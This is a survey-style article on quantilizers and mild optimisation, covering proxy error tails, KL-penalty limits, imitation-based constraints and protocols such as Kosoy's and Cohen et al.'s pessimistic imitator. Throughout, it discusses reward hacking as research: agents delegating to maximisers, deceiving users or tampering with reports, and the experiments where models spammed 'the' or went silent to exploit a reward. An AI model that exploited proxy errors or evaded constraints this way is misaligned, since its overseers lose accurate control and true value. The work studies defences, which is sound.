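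*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a LessWrong post, describes a stronger form of the worry and then offers an answer. The expected score of a random mixture of actions is an average of their scores, so a mixture can be optimal only if every action in it is optimal. An agent that judges itself by U therefore has an incentive to stop randomising. In the three-output example, the 0.25-quantilizer has an expected proxy score of 0.622, while a program that always chooses C would score 0.640.

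However, a quantilizer draws its self-modifications from the top fraction q of D, like any other action, rather than choosing them by maximising U. Taylor therefore replies that if an action drawn from D delegates to a maximiser with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. Arbital accordingly describes quantilizing as possible progress towards mild optimisation that stays mild under self-modification.

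The reply holds only while p is much smaller than q. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, meaning that D hands a task to an unrestricted maximiser once in 100,000 decisions. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 1,000 decisions. But for the task that only one in a million trusted actions can accomplish, q has to be smaller than p, so delegation could fill the entire top fraction. A reader commenting on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* thinks this would be typical of hard tasks. The commenter argues that the default way to do such tasks involves creating new optimisers, and that simple distributions over policies do not clearly separate policies that create optimisers from those that don't.

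Including safe forms of delegation in D may not help. Suppose that building another quantilizer and building a maximiser each have probability 1% under D, and that both plans score higher than any other. At q = 0.02 the agent would build each half the time. Building the maximiser would probably earn the higher proxy score of the two, and if so, at q = 0.01 the agent would always build it.

The same reader argues that a quantilizer is still stable if the bound on hidden cost is true. If delegation leads to a harm of size L, that harm is part of the action's hidden cost, so delegation contributes p × L to k. The expected loss from delegation is then at most p × L/q, which cannot exceed k/q. The argument is sound, but k has to include the harm from everything a successor might later do. The reader points out that estimating k from experience would require running the trusted agent many times,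 including its most dangerous behaviours.

Taylor's reply is therefore strongest when D records human behaviour in a limited setting and q is moderate. People cannot rewrite themselves to stop being quantilizers, so D would not include that kind of self-modification, although it might include building a successor. A broader D would make the agent more capable but would make harmful delegation harder to rule out.

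*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* tries to give the agent a reason to keep its limits. The agent judges each policy by its guaranteed true value, as in Taylor's worst-case calculation, rather than by U. For the three outputs, that value is 0.611 for the quantilizer with q = 0.51 but only 0.400 for always choosing C, as a maximiser of U would. The agent would therefore see becoming a maximiser of U as a loss.

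The post proves that if such an agent updates its goal in a particular way as it learns, then judging from the start, it never expects to do better by adopting a different goal. The update is awkward to compute because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. The reader also objects that most of the difficulty of achieving stability remains in the bound on the error. If the agent applies its worst-case judgement to whole histories, it has an incentive to stop people from taking actions that lead to unfamiliar situations, which would be a serious fault in a safety design.

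A different proposal, for risk-averse AI systems, avoids the pressure to stop randomising. It gives the agent diminishing returns from each further gain, which is compatible with maximising expected utility. In a discussion on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, one of its proponents called training a quantilizer an open problem. With current methods, the quantilizing step would probably be ordinary sampling code outside the model. That code would not rewrite itself, but the outputs it selects could include programs or instructions to other agents, and the p/q limit would keep harmful ones unlikely only if D gave them very little probability.

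## How the answer depends on the shape of the proxy's error

Defenders and sceptics of limited optimisation often have different kinds of error in mind. Limiting optimisation gives up value for little benefit if the proxy is slightly wrong about everything, but it may be the only protection if the proxy is badly wrong about a few rare actions. Carey worked out which strategy guarantees the most true value when errors fall where they do the most damage. Kwa and colleagues asked what happens when errors are random.

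### Guarantees against the worst errors

Carey calls the designers' position a robust reward problem. The agent knows U and D, but its performance depends on V. Carey splits V into the explicit reward U and an implicit reward, V − U, which is negative for actions that the proxy overvalues. The designers know that U − V averages at most some amount g under D. Carey reasons that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations.

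Carey writes this limit as k. It differs from the average hidden cost because undervalued actions can offset overvalued ones in the average. For the three outputs, the proxy undervalues A by 0.28 and B by 0.12, and overvalues C by 0.24. U − V therefore averages −0.191 under D, which doesn't show that the proxy overvalues C.

Suppose first that actions can be much worse than the proxy says but not much better, so that V exceeds U by at most m. Then U + m − V is never negative, and it averages at most g + m under D. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, so it can raise this average to at most (g + m)/q. Subtracting m gives the largest possible average of U − V, and the quantilizer's guaranteed true value is

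expected proxy score − g/q − m(1/q − 1).

If m is zero, g equals the average hidden cost k and the bound is Taylor's. Carey extends Taylor's optimality proof to other values of m. For any rival strategy, an adversary makes the action with the highest density ratio as bad as the limit on g allows, and every other action as good as m allows. Some quantilizer therefore has the best guarantee, and it may be the one with q = 1.

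An imitator is guaranteed D's expected score minus g. With m at zero, a quantilizer therefore improves on imitation for certain only if

rise in expected U > k(1/q − 1).

With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the expected score must rise by more than 0.9 for the quantilizer to have a better guarantee than imitation. That is impossible if scores run from 0 to 1, because the top tenth of D is part of D and pulls up its average. In general, the quantilizer's guarantee is better exactly when the average score in the top fraction q exceeds the average of the rest by more than k/q. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so no q at or below k gives a better guarantee than imitation.

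In the three-output example, the quantilizer with q = 0.51 raises the expected score by 0.069. Designers who knew that k was 0.0048 would need a rise of only 0.0046 to choose the quantilizer over imitating D. But designers who knew only that g was −0.191 and m was 0.28 would need a rise of 0.085, so they would imitate D and get a true value of 0.743 instead of 0.880.

Now suppose that losses have a limit but gains do not, so that V is never more than L below U. A quantilizer never takes the actions below its cut-off. An adversary can make those actions extremely good, which keeps the average of U − V under D within g, and impose the full loss L on every action the quantilizer does take. The quantilizer then gets its expected score minus L, whereas a maximiser is guaranteed the highest score minus L. Carey states as a theorem that no strategy can guarantee more than either pure optimisation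 or pure imitation. The proof supports only the weaker claim that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two, but this is enough to rule out any advantage for quantilizing.

Choosing which cheap laboratory test to run next might fit this case, because a wasted test costs a known sum and a discovery could be worth almost any amount. The maximiser's guarantee is better when the highest score exceeds D's average score by more than L − g.

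If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than D does and another less often, so an adversary can add a huge loss to the first and a compensating gain to the second, leaving D's average unchanged. For example, the adversary could lower the true value of C by 5,000 and raise that of B by about 204. Sampling from D would yield the same average as before, but the average for the quantilizer with q = 0.51, which never returns B, would fall by 196.

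| What designers know, besides g | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| V is at most m above U | A quantilizer, or imitation if the score rises too little | Expected score − g/q − m(1/q − 1) |
| V is at most L below U | Optimisation or imitation, whichever is higher | Highest score − L, or D's expected score − g |
| No limit in either direction | Imitation | D's expected score − g |

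The first case is plausible when a score counts everything good about an action and leaves out only some harms. In Carey's pinball task, for instance, the true value is the game score minus a penalty for an unwanted trick. The first case is less plausible for an agent with an open-ended task, whose actions could have large unforeseen benefits as well as harms.

The results for the other two cases depend on the designers knowing only the net error. If they can instead limit the average hidden cost to k, the k/q bound holds in all three cases. To estimate k, they have to compare U with V action by action and count only the overvaluations, rather than just compare the average score with the average true value.

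### Random errors with light and heavy tails

Carey's adversary is a pessimistic assumption, since real errors may not concentrate where they do the most harm. Kwa and colleagues model the proxy as U = V + X, where X is a random error independent of V. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/x³.

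In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain the difference by comparing the ways an action can reach a very high score. If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to consist of 5 from each as of 10 from the error alone, so selecting high scores also selects high true value. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|), a score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come entirely from the error as to split evenly. Extreme scores are then nearly all value or nearly all error, and whichever has the heavier tail produces most of them.

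Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the expected true value of the KL-penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. They prove a similar result for conditioning on a high score, where the agent samples actions from D and accepts only those that score above a threshold. This result requires the error to have a tail lighter than any exponential.

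They note that conditioning could model a satisficer that picks a random acceptable action. Such a satisficer is also a quantilizer, so the results for conditioning describe a quantilizer as q shrinks.

With heavy-tailed error, however, the expected true value of the accepted actions falls back to its average under D as the threshold rises, provided V has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If the error has a 1/x³ tail and the threshold is 1,000, an action with a true value of 10 is only 3% more likely to pass than one with a true value of 0. This advantage vanishes as the threshold rises, so the true values of the accepted actions end up distributed almost as they are under D. By comparison, with standard normal error and a threshold of 10, an action with a true value of 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as one with a true value of 0.

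### Why a tiny KL divergence does not help

A policy can also exploit heavy-tailed error while staying very close to D in KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under D are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from D.

One can construct such a policy by choosing a high score t, making scores above t occur with probability 10/t, and keeping all other relative probabilities the same. The average score rises by roughly 10 or more, because the policy scores at least t with probability 10/t. The KL divergence is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of the density ratio above t. The table compares a tail of 1/t³ with an exponential tail, exp(−t).

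| Score t | Chance of exceeding t under the new policy | KL divergence, 1/t³ tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, the policy needs about 10 units of KL divergence to gain the extra 10 points, however it gets them. With the heavy tail, it can gain them with almost no KL divergence by seeking rarer and more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues also prove that as the KL divergence approaches zero, the average of any light-tailed quantity returns to its value under D. So if V is light-tailed, in this limit the policy gains no true value, and all of its extra score is error.

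The density ratio shows the problem much more clearly. At t = 1,000, the new policy makes extreme scores 10 million times as likely as D does, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could not do. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from KL divergence at order 1 to the logarithm of the largest density ratio at infinite order. Order 2 is equivalent to chi-squared divergence. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average reward can rise, even where limiting KL divergence does not.

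The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under a fixed penalty, the score and the KL divergence would both grow, and that true value might rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the score is very high, a policy can give up some true quality with little loss of score, and use the KL divergence it saves to exploit the error.

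Kwa and colleagues tested this by training a language model with one billion parameters at a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for true value, and they added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used the word somewhat more often than normal. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The error was artificial, and they note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

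Capping the score removes the incentive to seek extreme errors. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a plan for testing limited optimisation, Benjamin Kolb proposes training on a smoothly capped reward with the usual KL penalty. This approximates a quantilizer because raising the score well above the cap adds almost nothing to the reward. But a cap can introduce its own error if true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers clipped its rewards.

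### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues call the return to D's average "catastrophic Goodhart", although it only erases what optimisation had gained. One reader of the earlier post objected that finishing where one started is not very bad, and might even reassure a developer. One author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The author added that selecting for error cannot push true value below average if the error is independent of V.

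The outcome may still be serious if D is an untrained or badly behaved model, since the developer has then gained nothing from alignment training. In Taylor's worst case, by contrast, the highest-scoring actions are the most harmful ones, so the expected harm can rise to 1/q times that of D. The assumption of independent error rules out this pattern, so a quantilizer's guarantee is useful mainly where errors depend on the action's true value or on what kind of action it is.

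### Evidence about the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-N on synthetic data, with N from 1 to 65,536, and averaged the results over 100 trials. They drew V and the error independently from several distributions, and in most cases V's standard deviation was twice the error's. In those cases the proxy's correlation with V was about 0.89, so the proxy would have looked good in ordinary use.

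With normal error, true value under best-of-N rose throughout as N increased. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student t error, both of which are heavy-tailed, it rose at first and began to fall at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, the reported peak is near 100,000, slightly beyond the largest N reported as tested. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, best-of-N never produced a clear gain.

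They also looked at the tails of two real reward models. A small one gave approximately normally distributed scores to 30,000 random strings of tokens. A larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave ambiguous results on random strings, but its scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed error, since it would be unusual for heavy tails in V and in the error to cancel out. But the samples were far too small to rule out errors that occur once in a million texts.

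*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found overoptimisation in similar systems, even though light tails should have prevented it if the errors were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, but they also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they measured.

### When errors depend on true value

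Dependence can defeat optimisation even if the errors are normal and average zero at every level of V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise, so the proxy is perfect for the best actions. But an extreme score is much more likely to come from a mediocre action with a large error than from an excellent one with none. True value therefore stops rising, however strong the selection. (They give its limit as 0, although it works out at 1.)

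*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

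If the means differ by 1, this is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 7 when they differ by 0.5. A moderate change in the spread of errors can therefore make a safe N harmful.

True value can also fall below average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if the error is normally distributed but varies most among the worst actions, strong enough selection drives true value towards its minimum. In one simulation where best-of-N failed this way, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

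When the error is heavy-tailed, its dependence on true value can reverse the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which large errors go with low true value. Optimisation then drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. To decide how hard to optimise, designers therefore need to know what kinds of action produce the extreme scores as well as the shape of the tail.

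Gui and colleagues measure this by plotting the average true value at each percentile of the proxy score. Best-of-N can get worse as N grows only if this curve turns down somewhere. On public data covering five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by N = 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% were correct less often than average.

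### Cutting off the top of the ranking

Under Taylor's premise, designers have no reason to discard the top of the ranking. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* proposes sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which would raise the limit on expected hidden cost from 10k to about 11k and lower the expected score.

Discarding the top-scoring actions raises true value if they are worse, on average, than the others the agent would choose, as C is in the three-output example. According to one answer to the question, discarding them makes sense if most of the disastrous actions score around the 99.99th percentile and the task needs only a 99th-percentile action.

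It is hard to know where bad actions fall in the proxy's ranking. In a discussion of *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, one reader suggested sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the highest-scoring actions. Another doubted that this would help much, expecting that range to contain bad actions too in most cases. Trimming the top also fails when good and bad actions get the same score. If cheating and honest solutions both pass every test, for example, trimming removes both.

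Designers who knew enough about the error would not need a percentile rule. *AISC team report: soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes an agent that knows how V and the error are distributed. The agent can calculate the expected true value at each proxy score and choose the action with the highest expected value. In one example, the error is normal, but its standard deviation varies randomly from action to action. A very high score then mainly indicates a noisy action, and the best choice has a score only slightly above average.

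The agent doesn't need to randomise here, because it is maximising a corrected score. But like Demski and Garrabrant, the team worried that the agent's beliefs about the error could be wrong, and concluded that limited optimisation might still be useful in that case.

### Deriving the amount of optimisation from the proxy's uncertainty

Demski and Garrabrant worried that designers would treat q as a knob to turn for better performance. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes calculating the amount of optimisation from a measured limit on the proxy's unreliability. Taylor had already done this for a limit on average error. Gillen's agent instead has a probability distribution over the possible true values of each action, and the method works as follows:

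1. The designers check the agent's beliefs against labelled examples of ordinary behaviour that they did not use in training. This gives a limit, B, on the average surprise under D, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the agent assigned to the correct value.
2. For a policy whose largest density ratio is 1/q, the average surprise can rise to at most (B + C)/q − C, where C is a constant that prevents negative terms.
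3. The agent considers every set of true values that satisfies this limit, and finds the policy with the highest expected true value in the worst case.

The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it excludes the highest-ranked actions. If the agent is very unsure about an action, the action's true value could be far below the estimate without being very surprising. The worst case therefore lowers the value of uncertain actions the most, and the agent may drop them even if they have the highest expected scores. As the designers' knowledge improves, B falls and the agent optimises harder.

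A reader replied that almost any method of restraint, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Designers therefore can't tell which design is best from the calculation alone, because they still have to decide which worst case resembles their own situation. Gillen agreed, but thought this worst-case problem was the right one to solve. Gillen also hoped that designers would be less tempted to change a q that came from theory than one they had picked by hand.

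The calculation requires a lot of data. If designers check n random actions from D and find no hidden costs, the share of actions with a hidden cost could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If scores and hidden costs both run from 0 to 1, k could also be that high. A useful q must exceed k, so this evidence cannot justify a q below about 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean samples would not be enough to support a q of 0.001.

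Gui and colleagues set a limit on N by experiment. They use half of their labelled data to look for a decline among the top-scoring answers. If they find one, they choose a maximum N and test it on the other half. The method reliably predicted where a limit would help, but a simpler measure of how accurately the proxy ranks answers did about as well. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts the strength of optimisation for each prompt, using an estimate of the tail of the proxy's own scores. This needs no labelled outcomes, but one cannot tell from scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

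Neither method can detect an error too rare to appear in its data. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores can change the result of best-of-10 by at most 0.1% of the range of true values. The same fault can change the result of best-of-10,000 by up to 63% of that range. They therefore advise against assuming that a rising curve will continue beyond the number of answers tested.

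## Whether trusted behaviour still constrains the agent in new situations and over many decisions

To estimate the proxy's error under D, designers need a D they can sample from, and it must still describe behaviour they trust when the agent meets a situation nobody has seen before. The k/q guarantee also covers only a single choice, whereas an agent on a long task makes thousands.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

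MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it, which makes a quantilizer a compromise between a person and a maximiser. The simplest way to get these weights is to record people doing the task. Designers can then check what happened after each recorded action. But the records don't cover situations that never came up, so the agent has nothing to sample from in those situations.

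A learned model of people can cover new situations because it gives a probability to any action in any situation. In an online discussion of quantilizers, one reader objected that a very accurate model would predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost no other actions to select from. If the model gives that action a probability of 99%, all other actions together have 1%. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise that 1% to at most 10%, so the agent does what the person would have done at least 90% of the time. A less accurate model spreads probability over more actions, but the reader pointed out that the extra spread reflects the learning algorithm more than the person.

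Another participant replied that when people don't use a plan, it is often because they never thought of it, not because they rejected it. Designers could therefore predict what the person would do under many slightly different conditions, such as with the options listed in another order, in a warmer room or with a few random words in mind, and pool the predictions. Some variations can distort the decision, as changing the temperature would if the person were deciding whether to wear a jacket. The participant thought the method would work in most cases, especially if designers chose the variations to suit each domain.

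The objection is weaker for written answers, since people can word the same answer in many ways. But if a thousand samples all describe the same plan in different words, a quantilizer still has little to choose between.

An inaccurate model of human behaviour can also force a quantilizer to use a much smaller q, as *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* illustrates with Sudoku. Suppose an AI can solve the puzzles, but not in the way people do, and usually makes a mistake when it imitates a person filling in a grid. If it gets each of 50 blank squares right 90% of the time, it completes about one grid in 200 correctly. A quantilizer based on this imitator needs a q of about 0.005 to solve the puzzle reliably, which raises the limit on hidden cost by a factor of 200, even though the task is easy for the person.

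Designers could also build D by hand. One suggestion in the same discussion was to make an action less probable the greater its measured impact on the world, which requires no model of people. A uniform distribution over the available options is simpler still. But then no record of human behaviour supports the premise that the average hidden cost k is small, so designers have to trust the impact measure or have some other reason to think bad options are scarce.

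### Doing no worse than the user would alone

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes using the user's own behaviour as a minimum standard for the AI. The AI and the user share one set of actions, which *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* compares to pressing buttons on one keyboard. At each step, the AI either acts or hands control to the user. Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" is that, judged by the user's beliefs, the AI should not make the expected outcome worse than if the user had carried on alone. Within that constraint, the AI maximises the user's expected utility.

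An AI that always hands over control satisfies the principle but is useless. To show that a better option exists, Kosoy outlines a protocol based on quantilizing:

1. The user reports how likely they are to have succeeded or failed by each future date if they continue alone.
2. The AI chooses a short stretch of behaviour by quantilizing the user's own policy. It ranks the possibilities by the chance of success that the user will report at the end.
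3. The user reports again, and the AI repeats the process.

The AI could raise the reported chance by deceiving the user or tampering with the report. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure. If the user correctly believes that the chance of failing within the next day is 0.1%, then the user's own policy has at most a 0.1% chance of causing corruption that day. At q = 0.1, the AI's chance of causing it is at most 1%.

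The stretches have to be short because people want help with tasks they would probably fail. A user who expects a 90% chance of eventually failing provides no useful bound on the agent's risk, but the same user may be nearly certain not to fail tomorrow. Risk still accumulates across stretches, and a hundred at 1% each could make corruption likely, so the gain from each stretch has to outweigh its risk.

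Kosoy presents the protocol only as evidence that the principle is achievable, and thinks better strategies may exist. The protocol also reduces performance. For example, an AI that plays chess this way would play much better than its user, but probably worse than a program that simply tries to win.

### An imitator is not the person it imitates

Developers of language models mostly train a base model to imitate human text, then penalise the agent for KL divergence from that model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty does not keep a capable agent's behaviour close to that of the people the model imitates.

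The KL divergence that matters is the agent's from the person, and it can be infinite even when both have a small divergence from the imitator. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time and matches the person the rest of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does.

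Training an imitator makes only the divergence of the person from the imitator small. It penalises the imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something people did, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such actions, but an optimiser can make them common if they score well.

A better imitator might be expected to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider an ideal one, which uses Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program that could generate the person's behaviour as a hypothesis, gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions. They then suppose that something happens for the first time, an unprecedented event E. The argument runs as follows:

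1. Take any hypothesis about the person. Another program behaves identically until E and from then on pursues a nearly maximal proxy score.
2. The second program is longer only by the code needed to recognise E, state the proxy and its target score, and search for a good policy. Call this extra length L bits.
3. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᴸ times that of the original hypothesis.
4. E has never happened, so both programs have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of past data can have changed their relative weights.
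5. The imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴸ to the person becoming a maximiser at E.

An agent can make this remote possibility its actual policy. Doing so adds at most about 0.69 × L nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the KL divergence. If L is 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the switch adds about 21 nats. This increase happens only once, however long the policy continues, because the imitator updates on the agent's actions and soon assigns a high probability to more of the same.

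More data helps extremely slowly. As the records grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex to describe, which raises L. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

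The theorem applies to an idealised imitator that nobody could run, and it leaves open how large L would be for a real model. The code includes a search procedure, which the paper describes as small but which might well take hundreds of bits. Even 300 bits, or about 208 nats, would far exceed the budgets of 10 or 20 nats tested in the paper. The theorem matters most for an agent whose permitted divergence keeps growing as it runs.

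Limiting total variation distance can be worse than limiting KL divergence. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 1%, an agent could give a probability of almost 1% to a disaster that people never cause, whereas any limit on the KL divergence from the people themselves would forbid it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the proxy become more likely, even if D is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

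### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The base model was Mixtral, a language model near the state of the art at the time, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

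They had trouble tuning the usual per-token penalty because it stopped constraining the agent once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy. They therefore built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. They gave three runs a budget of 20 nats and four a budget of 10, but discarded one of the four, in which the agent had learned much less than in the others.

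The agents learned to say little or nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher went silent early and switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it could not stay silent as consistently. Both agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget.

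GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the base model in 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat teacher to the base model in 11.3%. It preferred the 20-nat teacher to the 10-nat one 17.7% of the time, so more freedom to optimise made the teacher worse.

If a policy makes some behaviour nearly certain within a budget of 10 nats, the base model must produce that behaviour at least about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people who wrote the training text. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure how often real teachers behave this way.

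Lengthening conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget did not weaken the effect. The share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, although the average divergence per token fell. Developers should therefore monitor total divergence. Even a small allowance of 0.08 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats over 256 tokens and 208 nats over 2,600, the amount a 300-bit switch requires.

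The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that people rarely show, but it does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. Silence is probably the best policy for this reward, but as Cohen and colleagues note, that is not why it is simple. The conversations also did not depend on an unprecedented event.

### An imitator that asks for help

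Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps the still reasonably likely hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose two equally likely hypotheses remain about what an engineer would do when an unfamiliar alarm sounds.

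| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Stop the machine | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Disable the alarm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

An agent can always disable the alarm if its KL divergence from the ordinary average is allowed to reach ln 20, or about 3 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives disabling the alarm zero probability, so no finite KL limit would allow it.

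As long as the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never makes an action more likely than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the person. Designers can make the probability of ever discarding the correct hypothesis as small as they like by keeping more hypotheses, though the agent will then ask for help more often.

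The agent asks for help less often as it gains experience. An earlier theorem by Cohen and two collaborators shows that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. The probability could still fall almost as slowly as one over the cube root of the number of steps, which would mean about 15,000 requests in the first million steps.

The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every likely hypothesis. They also expect the constraint to limit how far an agent can surpass people. The constraint excludes only what the demonstrators never do, so harms they sometimes cause remain possible.

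According to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy's similar approach aims to avoid "traps", irreversible mistakes that most learning algorithms can discover only by making them. The agent takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person could take in the current situation, and otherwise hands control to the person. It hands over control less often as it learns. The proof that it performs well assumes that the person avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action.

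### What this implies for the 1/q bound

Cohen and colleagues prove nothing about quantilizers, but their argument implies that if a quantilizer samples from an imitator, the 1/q bound holds relative to the imitator's average hidden cost rather than people's. If people never cause some disaster and the imitator causes it once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer could cause it once in 100.

Designers who estimate k from records of human behaviour would therefore underestimate the risk. They need to sample from the imitator itself and check the hidden cost of what it does, including in situations unlike those in its training data. Its rare mistakes in such situations are hard to find, because nobody can list the situations beforehand.

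A quantilizer is still harder to exploit than an agent with a KL budget. Suppose the imitator would follow a particular plan with a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses once among complete policies with q = 0.01 would follow that plan with a probability of at most one in 10 million. An agent with a KL budget of 21 nats could follow it every time.

Combining a quantilizer with the pessimistic imitator would restore the original guarantee. If the quantilizer caps each action's probability at 1/q times the pessimistic imitator's, that probability is also at most 1/q times the person's. The agent would ask for help only if these caps left some probability unassigned.

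The protection is weaker if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. At q = 0.01, each decision allows a density ratio of up to 100, or about 6.6 bits. Over 46 decisions the total exceeds 300 bits, which is enough in principle to complete the 300-bit switch, provided no single decision needs more than about 6.6 bits.

### Many decisions in a row

The same multiplication affects a quantilizer even when D is a perfect record of human behaviour. Ten independent choices at q = 0.1 can each make an action ten times as likely as it is under D, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Designers could instead limit the whole sequence to being at most ten times as likely as it is under D, but the agent would then have very little freedom in each decision.

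| Number of decisions | Largest joint ratio with q = 0.1 each time | Value of q for each decision that keeps the joint ratio at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.79 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.98 |

With 100 decisions, the agent could discard only the worst 2% of ordinary actions each time, so it would be almost an imitator.

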